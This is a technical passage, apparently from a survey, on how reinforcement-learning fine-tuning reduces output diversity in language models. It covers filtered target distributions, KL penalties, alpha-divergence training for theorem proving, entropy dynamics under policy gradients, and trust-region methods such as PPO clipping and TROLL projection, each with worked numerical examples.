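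The feasible set alone does not prevent collapse. It includes every policy that always produces the same acceptable text, so T(F) equals one. Variety is preserved by choosing the policy in the set closest to the base model, and a training method that ends at a different policy can lose it.

### Fixing how often each behaviour appears

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, generalise the filter to limits on frequencies. The developer defines features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as a feature that equals 1 when a text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and sets a target for the average of each. The feasible set contains every distribution that meets all the targets. Its closest member to the base model has the form

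π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …),

after removing any output that no permitted distribution can produce. The numbers λ take whatever values meet the targets. Requiring a yes-or-no feature to average 1 gives the filtered model as a special case.

With a single yes-or-no feature, the projection rescales the probabilities of texts with the feature by one factor and those without it by another, so the odds within each group stay the same. If 7.4% of the base model's texts have the feature and the target is 50%, every text with the feature becomes 6.8 times as likely and every other text 0.54 times as likely. The result is 0.65 nats from the base model.

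When the targets fix the share of every behaviour, T(F) is the largest target, so the set bounds the top share. Caps on the shares also limit it. Under a cap of 0.4, maximising reward gave shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The I-projection gives 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, which keeps the base model's ratio between B and C. As with other limits on averages, the targets protect each prompt only if they apply to each prompt separately.

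### The biography experiment

Khalifa and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Of the biographies it generated, 7.4% were about women. They set a target of 50%, and the trained model reached 35.6% (36.7% in their table of results). In a second run, they set targets for four professions at once.

| Profession | Before | Target | After |
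|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.3% |
| Art | 10.0% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

In the hardest run, every biography had to be about a scientist and half had to be about women. Of the biographies the model generated, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

The exact projection would have met every target, and the shortfall has at least two sources. The method first estimates λ by weighting samples from the base model until their weighted average is close to the target. Khalifa and colleagues stopped this search once the squared error fell below 0.01. With one target of 50%, that tolerance allows averages from 40% to 60%, so the distribution they trained towards may already have fallen short of the target. The tolerance cannot explain the whole gap for scientists, because a shortfall of 20 percentage points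 is a squared error of 0.04.

The projection formula gives the relative probability of any two texts under the target distribution, but it does not generate text, so the method trains a copy of GPT-2 to imitate the target by reducing KL(target ‖ network). Training weights each sampled text by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model that produced it.

A separate test shows that the filtered model can be hard to imitate even with exact samples from it. To get such samples, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from the smallest GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". They held out 500 of these for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the others. At the lowest validation loss, only 56% of the fine-tuned model's texts contained the word. Longer training raised the figure, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

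Despite the gap, the method kept far more variety than reward maximisation did. Khalifa and colleagues looked for repeats among 10,000 samples from each model on a task that required very positive text. The model trained to maximise the target's probability as a reward wrote the same sentence all 10,000 times. With PPO and a KL penalty, two sentences made up 44% and 36% of the samples. None of the examples they list from their own method occurred more than once. A varied target therefore preserves variety only if the model is trained to match the whole distribution rather than to produce its most probable output.

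### Exact projection by sampling

If the check can be run at the time of use, there is no need to train a network to imitate the filtered model. Drawing from the base model until the check accepts an output gives exact samples from the filtered model, and takes 1/V drafts on average. That can be too many to be practical. The word "Wikileaks" appears in about 8 in 100,000 of GPT-2's texts, so if the check requires that word, each accepted text would take about 12,500 drafts.

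Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, reduce the cost by drawing drafts from a model q that is already close to the target, such as one trained by the method of Khalifa and colleagues. They accept a draft y with probability

min(1, P(y) / (c × q(y))),

where P is the target before rescaling and c is a constant that they choose. A larger c brings the accepted texts closer to the target but rejects more drafts. The error, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most the target's total probability on texts where P/q exceeds c. In a test on two simple known distributions, the error fell below 0.0001 while the method still accepted a quarter of the drafts.

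Given enough computing time, this can compute the projection to any desired precision. It suits tasks such as formal proof, where software can check every attempt. For mathematics problems whose answers the developer knows only for the training set, the model has to learn the filter instead.

### The filtered model as a limit of KL-penalised training

Under a pass-or-fail check, reward alone cannot single out the filtered model, because every policy that is always correct earns 1. A KL penalty does so in the limit, since the tilted policy approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. Dymetman also gives a formula for how close it is at any β. The tilted policy gives incorrect outputs a total probability of

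(1 − V) / (1 − V + V exp(1/β)).

With A and B as the correct behaviours in the running example, this is 8.4% at β = 1 and about one in 88,000 at β = 0.1.

The β needed to reach a given accuracy depends on V, the base model's own accuracy. For 90% accuracy, β must be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target accuracy and deriving β from an estimate of V. If all prompts share one β, a value that gives 90% accuracy on a prompt with V = 0.5 gives only 50% on a prompt with V = 0.1.

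Dropping β and training directly on the distance to the filtered model, π*, does not work with KL(π ‖ π*), the order that RL uses. This divergence is infinite whenever π gives any probability to an incorrect output, which a softmax policy always does. It cannot guide training because it has the same value for a policy that errs once in a million answers as for one that is nearly always wrong. The forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), is normally finite.

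### Networks that cannot represent the filtered model

The result for the limit as β approaches zero assumes that the network can represent any distribution. Dymetman's example with five outputs shows what can happen when it can't. The base model gives the outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The table adds the filtered model and a fully collapsed policy to the two policies compared earlier. The score is accuracy minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

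| Policy | Probabilities | Accuracy | KL(π ‖ π₀) | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0 |
| Filtered model with errors | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 | 0.07 |
| One dominant output | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 | 0.91 |
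| One output only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 | infinite |

The filtered model has the highest score at both values of β. If the network cannot represent it, then at β = 0.1 the best of the other three is the varied policy with errors, and at β = 0.01 it is the fully collapsed policy. Lowering β moves the ideal target towards the filtered model, but also makes small differences in accuracy outweigh large differences in variety. Measured by the forward divergence in the last column, the varied policy is the best of the three at any β.

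Language models plausibly find collapsed policies easier to represent than filtered ones. To produce one fixed text, a network only has to learn the next token at each step. To match the filtered model, it has to multiply each token's base probability by

(chance of an acceptable output after adding the token) / (chance before adding it).

The projection requires predicting, from an unfinished answer, how often the base model would complete it acceptably. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks, no standard language model can make this prediction exactly.

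Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its third token based only on the second, so it cannot directly match the third token to the first.

| β | Most likely sequence | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
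|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0, 0 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, which it can produce by copying. At β = 0.1, it puts nearly all of it on just one of them. Accuracy approached 100% and entropy fell in the same way for eight randomly generated base models.

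Dymetman correctly objects that the same restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. Those policies are inaccurate, however. The one with the smallest forward divergence is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. In this example, a restricted network has to give up either variety or accuracy, and the choice of divergence determines which. The argument for extending this to real language models is qualitative, as Dymetman acknowledges, because nobody has measured how far a large network falls short of representing its filtered model.

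Dymetman also removed the restriction by letting the third token depend on both earlier ones. The policy could then represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β, because the early gradient for accuracy pulled the policy towards a single output before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the collapse was at least partly due to the path training took.

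### Accuracy against coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train a language model towards the filtered model using a family of distances called *α-divergences*. The distance approaches the forward divergence KL(π* ‖ π) as α approaches 0, and the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ π*) as α approaches 1. For values of α in between, the distance is finite even when the policy produces unacceptable outputs.

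In practice, the method replaces the pass-or-fail reward with

(π*(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

capped at 10. An incorrect answer earns −1. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the policy produces four times less often than the filtered model would earns 1.83, and one that it produces four times too often earns −0.65. The reward therefore pushes back against a correct answer that has become too common. At α = 0.999, the same two answers earn 0.001 and −0.001, which makes the reward almost pass-or-fail again. Calculating π* requires V for each problem, and the method estimates this from the four answers it samples anyway.

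Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. They tested it on 200 other theorems, with 256 attempts at each. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 does. Tactics are the commands that make up a Lean proof, and premises are the earlier results the proof uses.

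| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |

Raising α increased accuracy but reduced coverage and the variety of proof steps. With 256 attempts at each of the 200 test problems, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the base model, while the model trained with α = 0.25 solved 4 more than the base model. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 samples.

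The comparison with a strong KL penalty is much closer. GRPO with β = 0.1 came within three problems of α = 0.25 on coverage and within 1.3 points on accuracy. Small differences between settings look unreliable, since α = 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 gave coverage of 84.5%, 86.0% and 81.5%. The entropy figures cover all attempted proofs, so part of the drop in entropy may come from abandoning approaches that did not work.

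None of these models came close to the projection. The filtered model would succeed on the first attempt at every theorem the base model can ever prove, which includes at least 86.5% of the test set. The model trained with α = 0.25 succeeded on 62% of first attempts, so much of its variety came with the errors that the filter is supposed to remove.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence, since the filtered base model is itself a diverse target. GX-Chen and colleagues had argued that a sufficiently flexible policy would reach the same target under either direction of the KL divergence. Results vary widely with α, which suggests that policies don't fully reach the target in practice. The network could be not flexible enough, or the path of training could be the cause. Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during a run to find out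 which, but they have not tried it.

### Training towards stated proportions

Two methods from 2026 replace the filtered model with a target that does not depend on the base model's preferences. *Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a second term to GRPO. This term is the mean squared difference between two sets of shares, computed for each group of eight sampled answers. The target shares are proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is a temperature, and the policy's shares are proportional to the exponential of each answer's average log-probability per token.

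This constraint is weaker than it looks, because the target covers only the sampled answers and so cannot bring back a method missing from the group. If seven of the eight answers use method A and all eight earn the same reward, the target gives A seven eighths of the probability. Averaging over tokens also hides large differences. Two 500-token answers whose average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.01 have nearly equal shares in the calculation, even though one is about 148 times as likely as the other. Matching these shares to the target perfectly would therefore not make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(reward/τ), although the paper concludes that it would.

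The experiments used optimisation puzzles such as finding short routes, where many answers are valid but few are good. The score measured the quality of the model's solution relative to a standard algorithm's, with zero for invalid answers. DMPO scored 43.9% on text puzzles, against 40.1% for GRPO. On puzzles with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image puzzles, so the gain there came from combining it with GRPO.

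The evidence that DMPO preserved variety is indirect. With 16 attempts per image puzzle, its quality score reached 58.3%, while GRPO's levelled off at 51.9%. *Beyond Mode Collapse* takes this gap as a sign that DMPO keeps several good solutions available. But a model could also score higher by finding better solutions without keeping more of them, and nobody counted the distinct solutions each model gave. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training.

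*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), developed at Meta, sets targets for behaviours directly. It sorts each group of sampled answers into categories and rewards the categories that appear less often than the target requires. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues derive the reward from several distances. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five categories, and a group of 16 answers has 15 in one category and 1 in another. The method rewards the single answer, because its category makes up only about 6% of the group.

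| Distance | Reward formula | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | target − frequency | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | target / frequency − 1 | −0.79 | 2.20 |
| Reverse KL | ln(target / frequency) | −1.54 | 1.16 |

The three missing categories receive nothing, because they contain no answers to reward. This mattered in the experiments, which used the language of the solution as the category. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, wrote nearly all its mathematics in English and its programs in Python. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in five natural languages or five programming languages, which brought its output close to an even mix of languages.

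The model then lost the mix when trained on correctness alone, concentrating on Chinese for one set of mathematics problems, on Spanish for another, and mostly on Python for programming. Adding the distributional reward moved the frequencies towards the target, both when the target was an even split and when it excluded two of the five languages. On the uneven target, the rewards based on KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence came closer than the one based on squared error.

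Because the distributional reward competes with correctness, the target is not a hard limit. With weight w on correctness and 1 − w on the squared-error objective, and leaving aside GRPO's own adjustments, the best share for a language is

target + (w / (1 − w)) × (its accuracy − average accuracy),

as long as no share falls below zero. Kulkarni and colleagues tested weights from 0.55 to 0.9. If the model is 5 points more accurate in one language than its average over the five, that language's best share is 26% at a weight of 0.55 and 65% at 0.9, although the target is 20%.

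If the model fully met the even target on each prompt, each of the five languages would make up a fifth of the answers. The target covers only the categories the developer has named, so the model could still solve every problem by the same method in all five languages.

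## Theory of the training path: limits on each update

Theorems about the best policy don't show how training reaches it, and the path matters most when several behaviours earn the same reward. Policy gradients tend to make common answers more common. The usual safeguard, a trust region re-centred at every update, limits how far this can go in each update but not over the whole of training.

### Why policy gradients lower entropy

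An update sharpens the distribution when it makes a common token more likely or a rare one less likely, and flattens it when it does the reverse. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens with high advantages are also the common ones.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formula. For a small policy-gradient step of size α at one position in the text, the expected change in entropy is approximately

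ΔH ≈ −α × E[A(a) × L(a′) × u(a)·u(a′)],

where a and a′ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy. A(a) is the advantage of token a. L(a′) is the log-probability of a′ minus the policy's average log-probability, so it is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. The vector u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the weights, and the product u(a)·u(a′) measures how far a step that raises one token's log-probability also raises the other's. If every token has its own logit, the formula simplifies to

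ΔH ≈ −α Σ π(a)² A(a) L(a).

Suppose there are two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50 nats. The common action earns a reward of 1 and the rare one earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for the common action and −0.8 for the rare one. L is 0.28 for the common action and −1.11 for the rare one. Rewarding the common action and penalising the rare one each contribute 0.035 to the sum, so a step of size 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.007 nats.

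If only the rare action earns the reward, the signs reverse and entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy keeps rising until both actions have a probability of 0.5. After that, the rewarded action is the more common one, and entropy falls towards zero.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. For the base model in the three-behaviour example, this threshold is 0.36, so only a push towards A lowers entropy. They also show that these effects cancel to first order when averaged over samples from the policy, so entropy drifts only if advantages are related to how common the tokens are.

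In language models, log-probability and advantage are usually positively correlated, because a well-trained base model already gives better answers more probability. Petrenko and colleagues point out that this lowers entropy even when training uses each batch only once. Reusing a batch for several gradient steps lowers it further. Jin and colleagues describe two remedies that act directly on the tokens responsible. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of a few tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage, while KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on such tokens.

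### Outcomes with equal rewards

The entropy formula concerns single tokens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, treats the choice of a whole outcome as one action. Each outcome has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps. The ratio between the shares of outcomes i and j then changes according to

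d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j.

The update weights each outcome's advantage by its current share, so a common outcome can gain on a better but rarer one. Suppose A, B and C have shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.64, so share times advantage is 0.156 for A and 0.036 for B, and A's lead over B grows even though B has the higher reward.

This lead is temporary because once C has nearly gone, A's reward is below average and B starts to recover. With exact gradients, softmax training eventually reaches the best outcome, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that the initial products determine the winner. With a finite number of samples, however, B may become too rare to appear in any batch before it can recover.

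They also argue that collapse does not require unequal rewards, but this depends on what else the policy produces. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the outcomes' shares don't change. If A and B earn the same reward and C earns less, A and B have the same positive advantage, and the share of the more common one grows faster.

Suppose A and B earn a reward of 1, C earns 0.5, and training starts from the base shares. Projected ascent stopped at 0.6 A and 0.4 B on this problem because it removed C completely. Softmax training never does, so A's share keeps growing relative to B's. Solving the equations gives these shares.

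| C | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 50% | 30% |
| 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 90.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 96.5% | 3.5% |

In the limit, A has all the probability, although B is just as good. The process is slow, and each of the last two rows takes about nine times as long to reach as the row before it. C's reward affects only how fast this happens.

This is one mechanism by which the course of training could decide between equally correct solutions, as d'Aliberti and colleagues hold that it does. It may also help explain why most runs collapsed onto the number the base model already favoured when GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model to pick 1 or 2. Badly formatted replies earned less reward in that experiment, as C does here.

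Sinha and colleagues' equation describes only the part of the update that comes from reward, because an entropy bonus or KL penalty adds its own gradient. They state that the equation holds regardless of these terms. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps A and B in the same ratio as in the base model.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the extra weight that common outcomes receive, and the equation becomes

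d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) × R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. If two outcomes tie, the second term pulls their shares together. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for non-negative rewards, the shares converge to r_i / R. With the original rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the final shares are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, so the top share ends below the base model's 0.5.

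Shares proportional to reward are not always desirable. C gets 21% although its reward is half of A's, and adding a constant to every reward would flatten the shares further. A thousand poor outcomes with a reward of 0.01 each would together get 91% of the probability, leaving 9% for a single outcome with a reward of 1. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this problem because every correct outcome gets an equal share and incorrect ones get nothing.

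The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of sampled answers, with a floor to avoid extreme weights. It needs a program that recognises when two answers are the same outcome, because if every distinct text counted as a separate outcome, all the texts in a group would usually have the same frequency and the correction would do nothing.

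Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, an open-weight Google model, on puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. The table shows what percentage of the valid answers appeared in samples from each trained model.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but it is unclear whether IPS-GRPO preserved existing variety or added to it, because there are no figures for the untrained model. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With a floor of 0.2 on the causal graphs, coverage was 43.9% with groups of 16 answers, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.

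The comparison in the drug-design experiment looks less reliable. On the ALL-AMIDE task at a threshold of 0.80, REINVENT found about one molecule and IPS-GRPO found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues reported 5,433 molecules for REINVENT with twice the budget on a task with the same name and threshold, so the gap between the two methods probably depends heavily on the set-up.

In a smaller experiment, an agent on a grid could reach goal A by 35 paths and goal B by 7, for the same reward. After training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, the agent almost always went to A. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have led to A 83% of the time, so path counts alone do not explain the collapse. IPS-GRPO preserved variety across goals, reaching both at similar frequencies, but still used only a few of the paths to each.

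### What a moving set guarantees

Trust regions were not designed to preserve variety. Their purpose is to keep the new policy close enough to the one that generated the samples for those samples to predict its reward. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the true gain is at least the predicted gain minus

2 × ξ × T(T − 1) × D²,

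where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, T is the maximum number of tokens, and D is the largest distance between the two policies at any position. The distance here is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, even D = 0.001 gives a deduction of about 2, which is more than any possible gain. When the guarantee does apply, it promises a higher reward, and a collapsed policy can have the highest reward of all.

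Petrenko and colleagues prove a separate bound on entropy. If PPO's ratio of new to old probability stays between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high for every possible token, then

(1 − ε_low) × H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) × H_old.

The upper bound follows from two facts. The new policy's entropy is at most the average of −ln π_old under the new policy, because the difference is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Each token's weight in that average is at most 1 + ε_high times its old weight. Swapping the two policies gives the lower bound.

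With both limits at 0.2, one update (all the gradient steps on one batch) keeps at least 80% of the entropy. The next update starts from the new policy, so the reductions can compound. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the original entropy, after ten updates and to about 0.001% after fifty.

The trust region limits how fast the policy can collapse onto one behaviour, but it does not prevent the collapse. With only the upper limit, applied to whole behaviours, A could go from 50% to 100% in four updates. The lower limit slows this, because the other behaviours must together keep at least 80% of their share at each update, but A can still reach 95% after ten updates and 99.4% after twenty.

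A limit on KL divergence compounds in the same way. If each update may move the policy by at most 0.01 nats, measured as KL(new ‖ old), the probability of A can rise from 50% to over 99% in ten updates and reach 100% on the eleventh. The eleven updates total at most 0.11 nats, but the final policy is 0.69 nats from the base model. KL divergences along a path do not add up to the divergence between its ends, so a small total does not show that the policy has stayed close to the base model.

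Per-token limits are weaker still for long answers, because the token ratios multiply. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, limits the geometric average of the token ratios in a whole answer. With the settings Petrenko and colleagues describe, this average must stay between 0.9997 and 1.0004. Within that limit, the probability of a 3,000-token answer can still fall to 41% of its old value or rise to 3.3 times that value.

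### Why clipping does not enforce the limit

The entropy bound assumes that the ratio limit holds, but PPO does not enforce that limit. Clipping removes a sampled token's gradient only once its ratio has left the band in the direction its advantage favours. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the result as a one-sided trust region. If an update takes the policy outside the permitted set, projection brings it back, but clipping does not.

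A single gradient step can overshoot the band. Gradients from other tokens can then push the ratio further out, because all tokens share the same weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, measured this on standard RL benchmarks rather than language models. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the intended maximum was 1.2. Among a million samples, the overall gradient met their condition for pushing an out-of-range ratio further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Language-model training uses very small learning rates, so the problem may be smaller there.

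PPO also checks only the tokens that the model sampled. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. If the batch contains only the common token, training can raise its probability to 0.96 without exceeding a ratio of 1.2. The alternative then falls to 0.04, a fifth of its old value, and entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.17 nats, which is a third of its old value instead of the guaranteed 80%. If a token's probability is above 0.83, a limit of 1.2 lets it rise to 1, so *BandPO* (2026) calls the upper limit vacuous for highly probable actions. Wang, He and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, bounding the sampled action's ratio does not bound the KL divergence.

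The band restricts rare tokens much more tightly than common ones. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of 100 triggers clipping, although little probability has moved. Their alternative, DPPO, blocks an update when an estimate of the distance between the two distributions is too large. This test is better, but it still only removes gradients. Another recent method, TROLL, projects the token distributions.

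Clipping can also change entropy by itself. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the change in entropy into a part from reward and a part from each clipping limit. If the rewards are random, the reward part is zero on average, but the clipping parts remain. The upper limit mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more likely, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly stops penalties from making rare tokens even less likely, which raises entropy. The directions of these effects depend on a few tokens having most of the probability, as is typical of pretrained language models.

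Qi and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they removed only the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. When they removed only the lower limit, learning was faster at first, but entropy then collapsed and reward fell. With both removed, learning was fast and stable. A looser limit can therefore preserve more entropy than a tighter one.

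Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding also affects clipping. Storing log-probabilities in the 16-bit bfloat16 format biases the calculated ratios upwards, so they reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. The error changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet in a run using DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper limit of 0.28, entropy had collapsed before they corrected the error and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, and rose afterwards.

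### Fixed sets and resets

Suppose instead that every behaviour's share must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times its share in the base model for the whole run. The losses cannot compound, because the same limits apply to every update. A's share can never exceed 60%, and entropy can never fall below 80% of its starting value. Likewise, a fixed KL ball of radius 0.01 caps A's share at 57%, however many updates there are.

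These ratio limits also reduce the reward the policy can reach. The best policy within them is (0.6, 0.24, 0.16), which raises expected reward from 0.870 to 0.896, a fifth of the possible gain. On a prompt where the base model is right 1% of the time, the trained model could be right at most 1.2% of the time. A fixed set loose enough to permit large improvements on such prompts also permits much more concentration elsewhere.

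Resetting the reference model, as NVIDIA did, means the feasible set is no longer fixed, though it moves only at each reset rather than at every update. With the ratio limits above, each period between resets can remove up to 20% of the entropy. A run with four resets has five periods, so it keeps at least 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its initial entropy, however many updates it takes. If the developer resets whenever progress stalls, there is no limit on the number of periods or on how concentrated the policy can eventually become.

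With a KL penalty, if training reaches the best policy before every reset, each period applies the factor exp(reward/β) again, so m periods with penalty β lead to exactly the same policy as one period with penalty β/m. In the example with β = 1, A has 56% after one period, 82% after ten and more than 99.99% after a hundred. To bound total drift, a developer has to fix the number of resets in advance or add a second, wider limit around the original base model.

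## Training experiments with projections, KL penalties and entropy targets

Projection returns the policy to a feasible set, which PPO's clipping does not do. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) made projection efficient enough for language-model training. Its feasible set is a trust region around the previous policy, so it moves with every update. Other methods don't project the policy, but either steer its entropy towards a target or penalise its distance from a reference model.

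### How TROLL projects a token distribution

After a gradient step, the network assigns new probabilities to the next token at each position of a sampled answer. Call this distribution π_new, and the one that generated the answer π_old. TROLL replaces π_new with the distribution π that minimises

KL(π ‖ π_new), subject to KL(π ‖ π_old) ≤ ε,

with ε = 0.05 nats by default. If π_new already meets the limit, it stays as it is. Otherwise the solution is

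π(a) ∝ exp((η ln π_old(a) + ln π_new(a)) / (η + 1)),

which averages the two sets of log-probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one. The number η is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. At η = 0 the formula gives π_new, and as η grows it approaches π_old.

Finding η is a problem in one variable, however large the vocabulary. TROLL maximises the dual function

D(η) = −ηε − (η + 1) ln Σ exp((η ln π_old(a) + ln π_new(a)) / (η + 1))

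over η ≥ 0, where the sum runs over the tokens a. The slope of D is KL(π ‖ π_old) − ε, so at the maximum the projected distribution lies exactly on the boundary of the trust region. D has a single peak, and a simple search finds it by evaluating several values of η and narrowing the interval around the best one.

Suppose the old probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update changes them to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The new distribution is 0.38 nats from the old one, far over the limit. The solution is η ≈ 2.6, which gives the old log-probabilities a weight of 72%. The projected probabilities are then about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12.

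These changes add up, as they do with any moving trust region. If every update favoured A as much as allowed, the probability of A could rise from 50% to 100% in five updates.

TROLL differentiates through the projection, including the dependence of η on the network's output, so constrained tokens still contribute gradients, unlike with clipping.

The projection changes the training objective but not the network's output. Becker and colleagues sample the next batch from the unprojected network. To keep the network close to its projection π, they subtract KL(π_new ‖ π) from the objective and treat π as a fixed target. The limit therefore holds exactly for the projected distribution but only approximately for the unprojected network, which is the model users would get.

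Qwen3 models choose among 151,936 tokens, and storing all those probabilities for eight answers of 256 tokens takes 1.16 GiB. TROLL instead keeps the most likely tokens at each position until they cover 99.999% of the probability, up to a maximum of 64, and always includes the sampled token. Five to ten tokens are usually enough to reach that coverage. Every other token gets a tiny default probability. If the old and new distributions have the same most likely tokens, with the same total probability, this approximation can push the true divergence above the limit of 0.05, but by less than 0.001. TROLL added 9% to the running time of a 4-billion-parameter model.

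A KL limit in this order does little to protect rare options. A single update within the limit of 0.05 could remove options that make up 4.9% of the distribution.

### The robotics version and its entropy floor

TROLL adapts a method for simulated robots from *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Otto, Becker and colleagues, 2021). That paper used Gaussian policies, in which the network outputs an average action and a covariance that describes the spread around it. The method projects the average action and the covariance separately for each state, and the paper compared three distances for the covariance. The Frobenius projection averages the old and new covariances, the Wasserstein projection averages their square roots, and the KL projection averages their inverses.

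The choice of projection affects the policy's entropy. Otto and colleagues prove that the Frobenius and Wasserstein projections have at least as much entropy as the less random of the old and new policies. For the KL projection, they prove only that its entropy is at most that of the more random policy, so it can have less entropy than both. They suggest this could explain why many KL trust regions lose entropy too quickly.

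Token distributions can behave the same way, because the KL projection gives more weight to tokens that are likely under both policies. Suppose the old policy splits its probability 60/40 between tokens A and B, the new one splits it 40/60 between B and C, and each gives the remaining token 0.01%. Averaging their log-probabilities equally gives B 96%. This distribution is far more concentrated than either policy, but reaching it requires a trust region of 0.88 nats, much wider than TROLL's.

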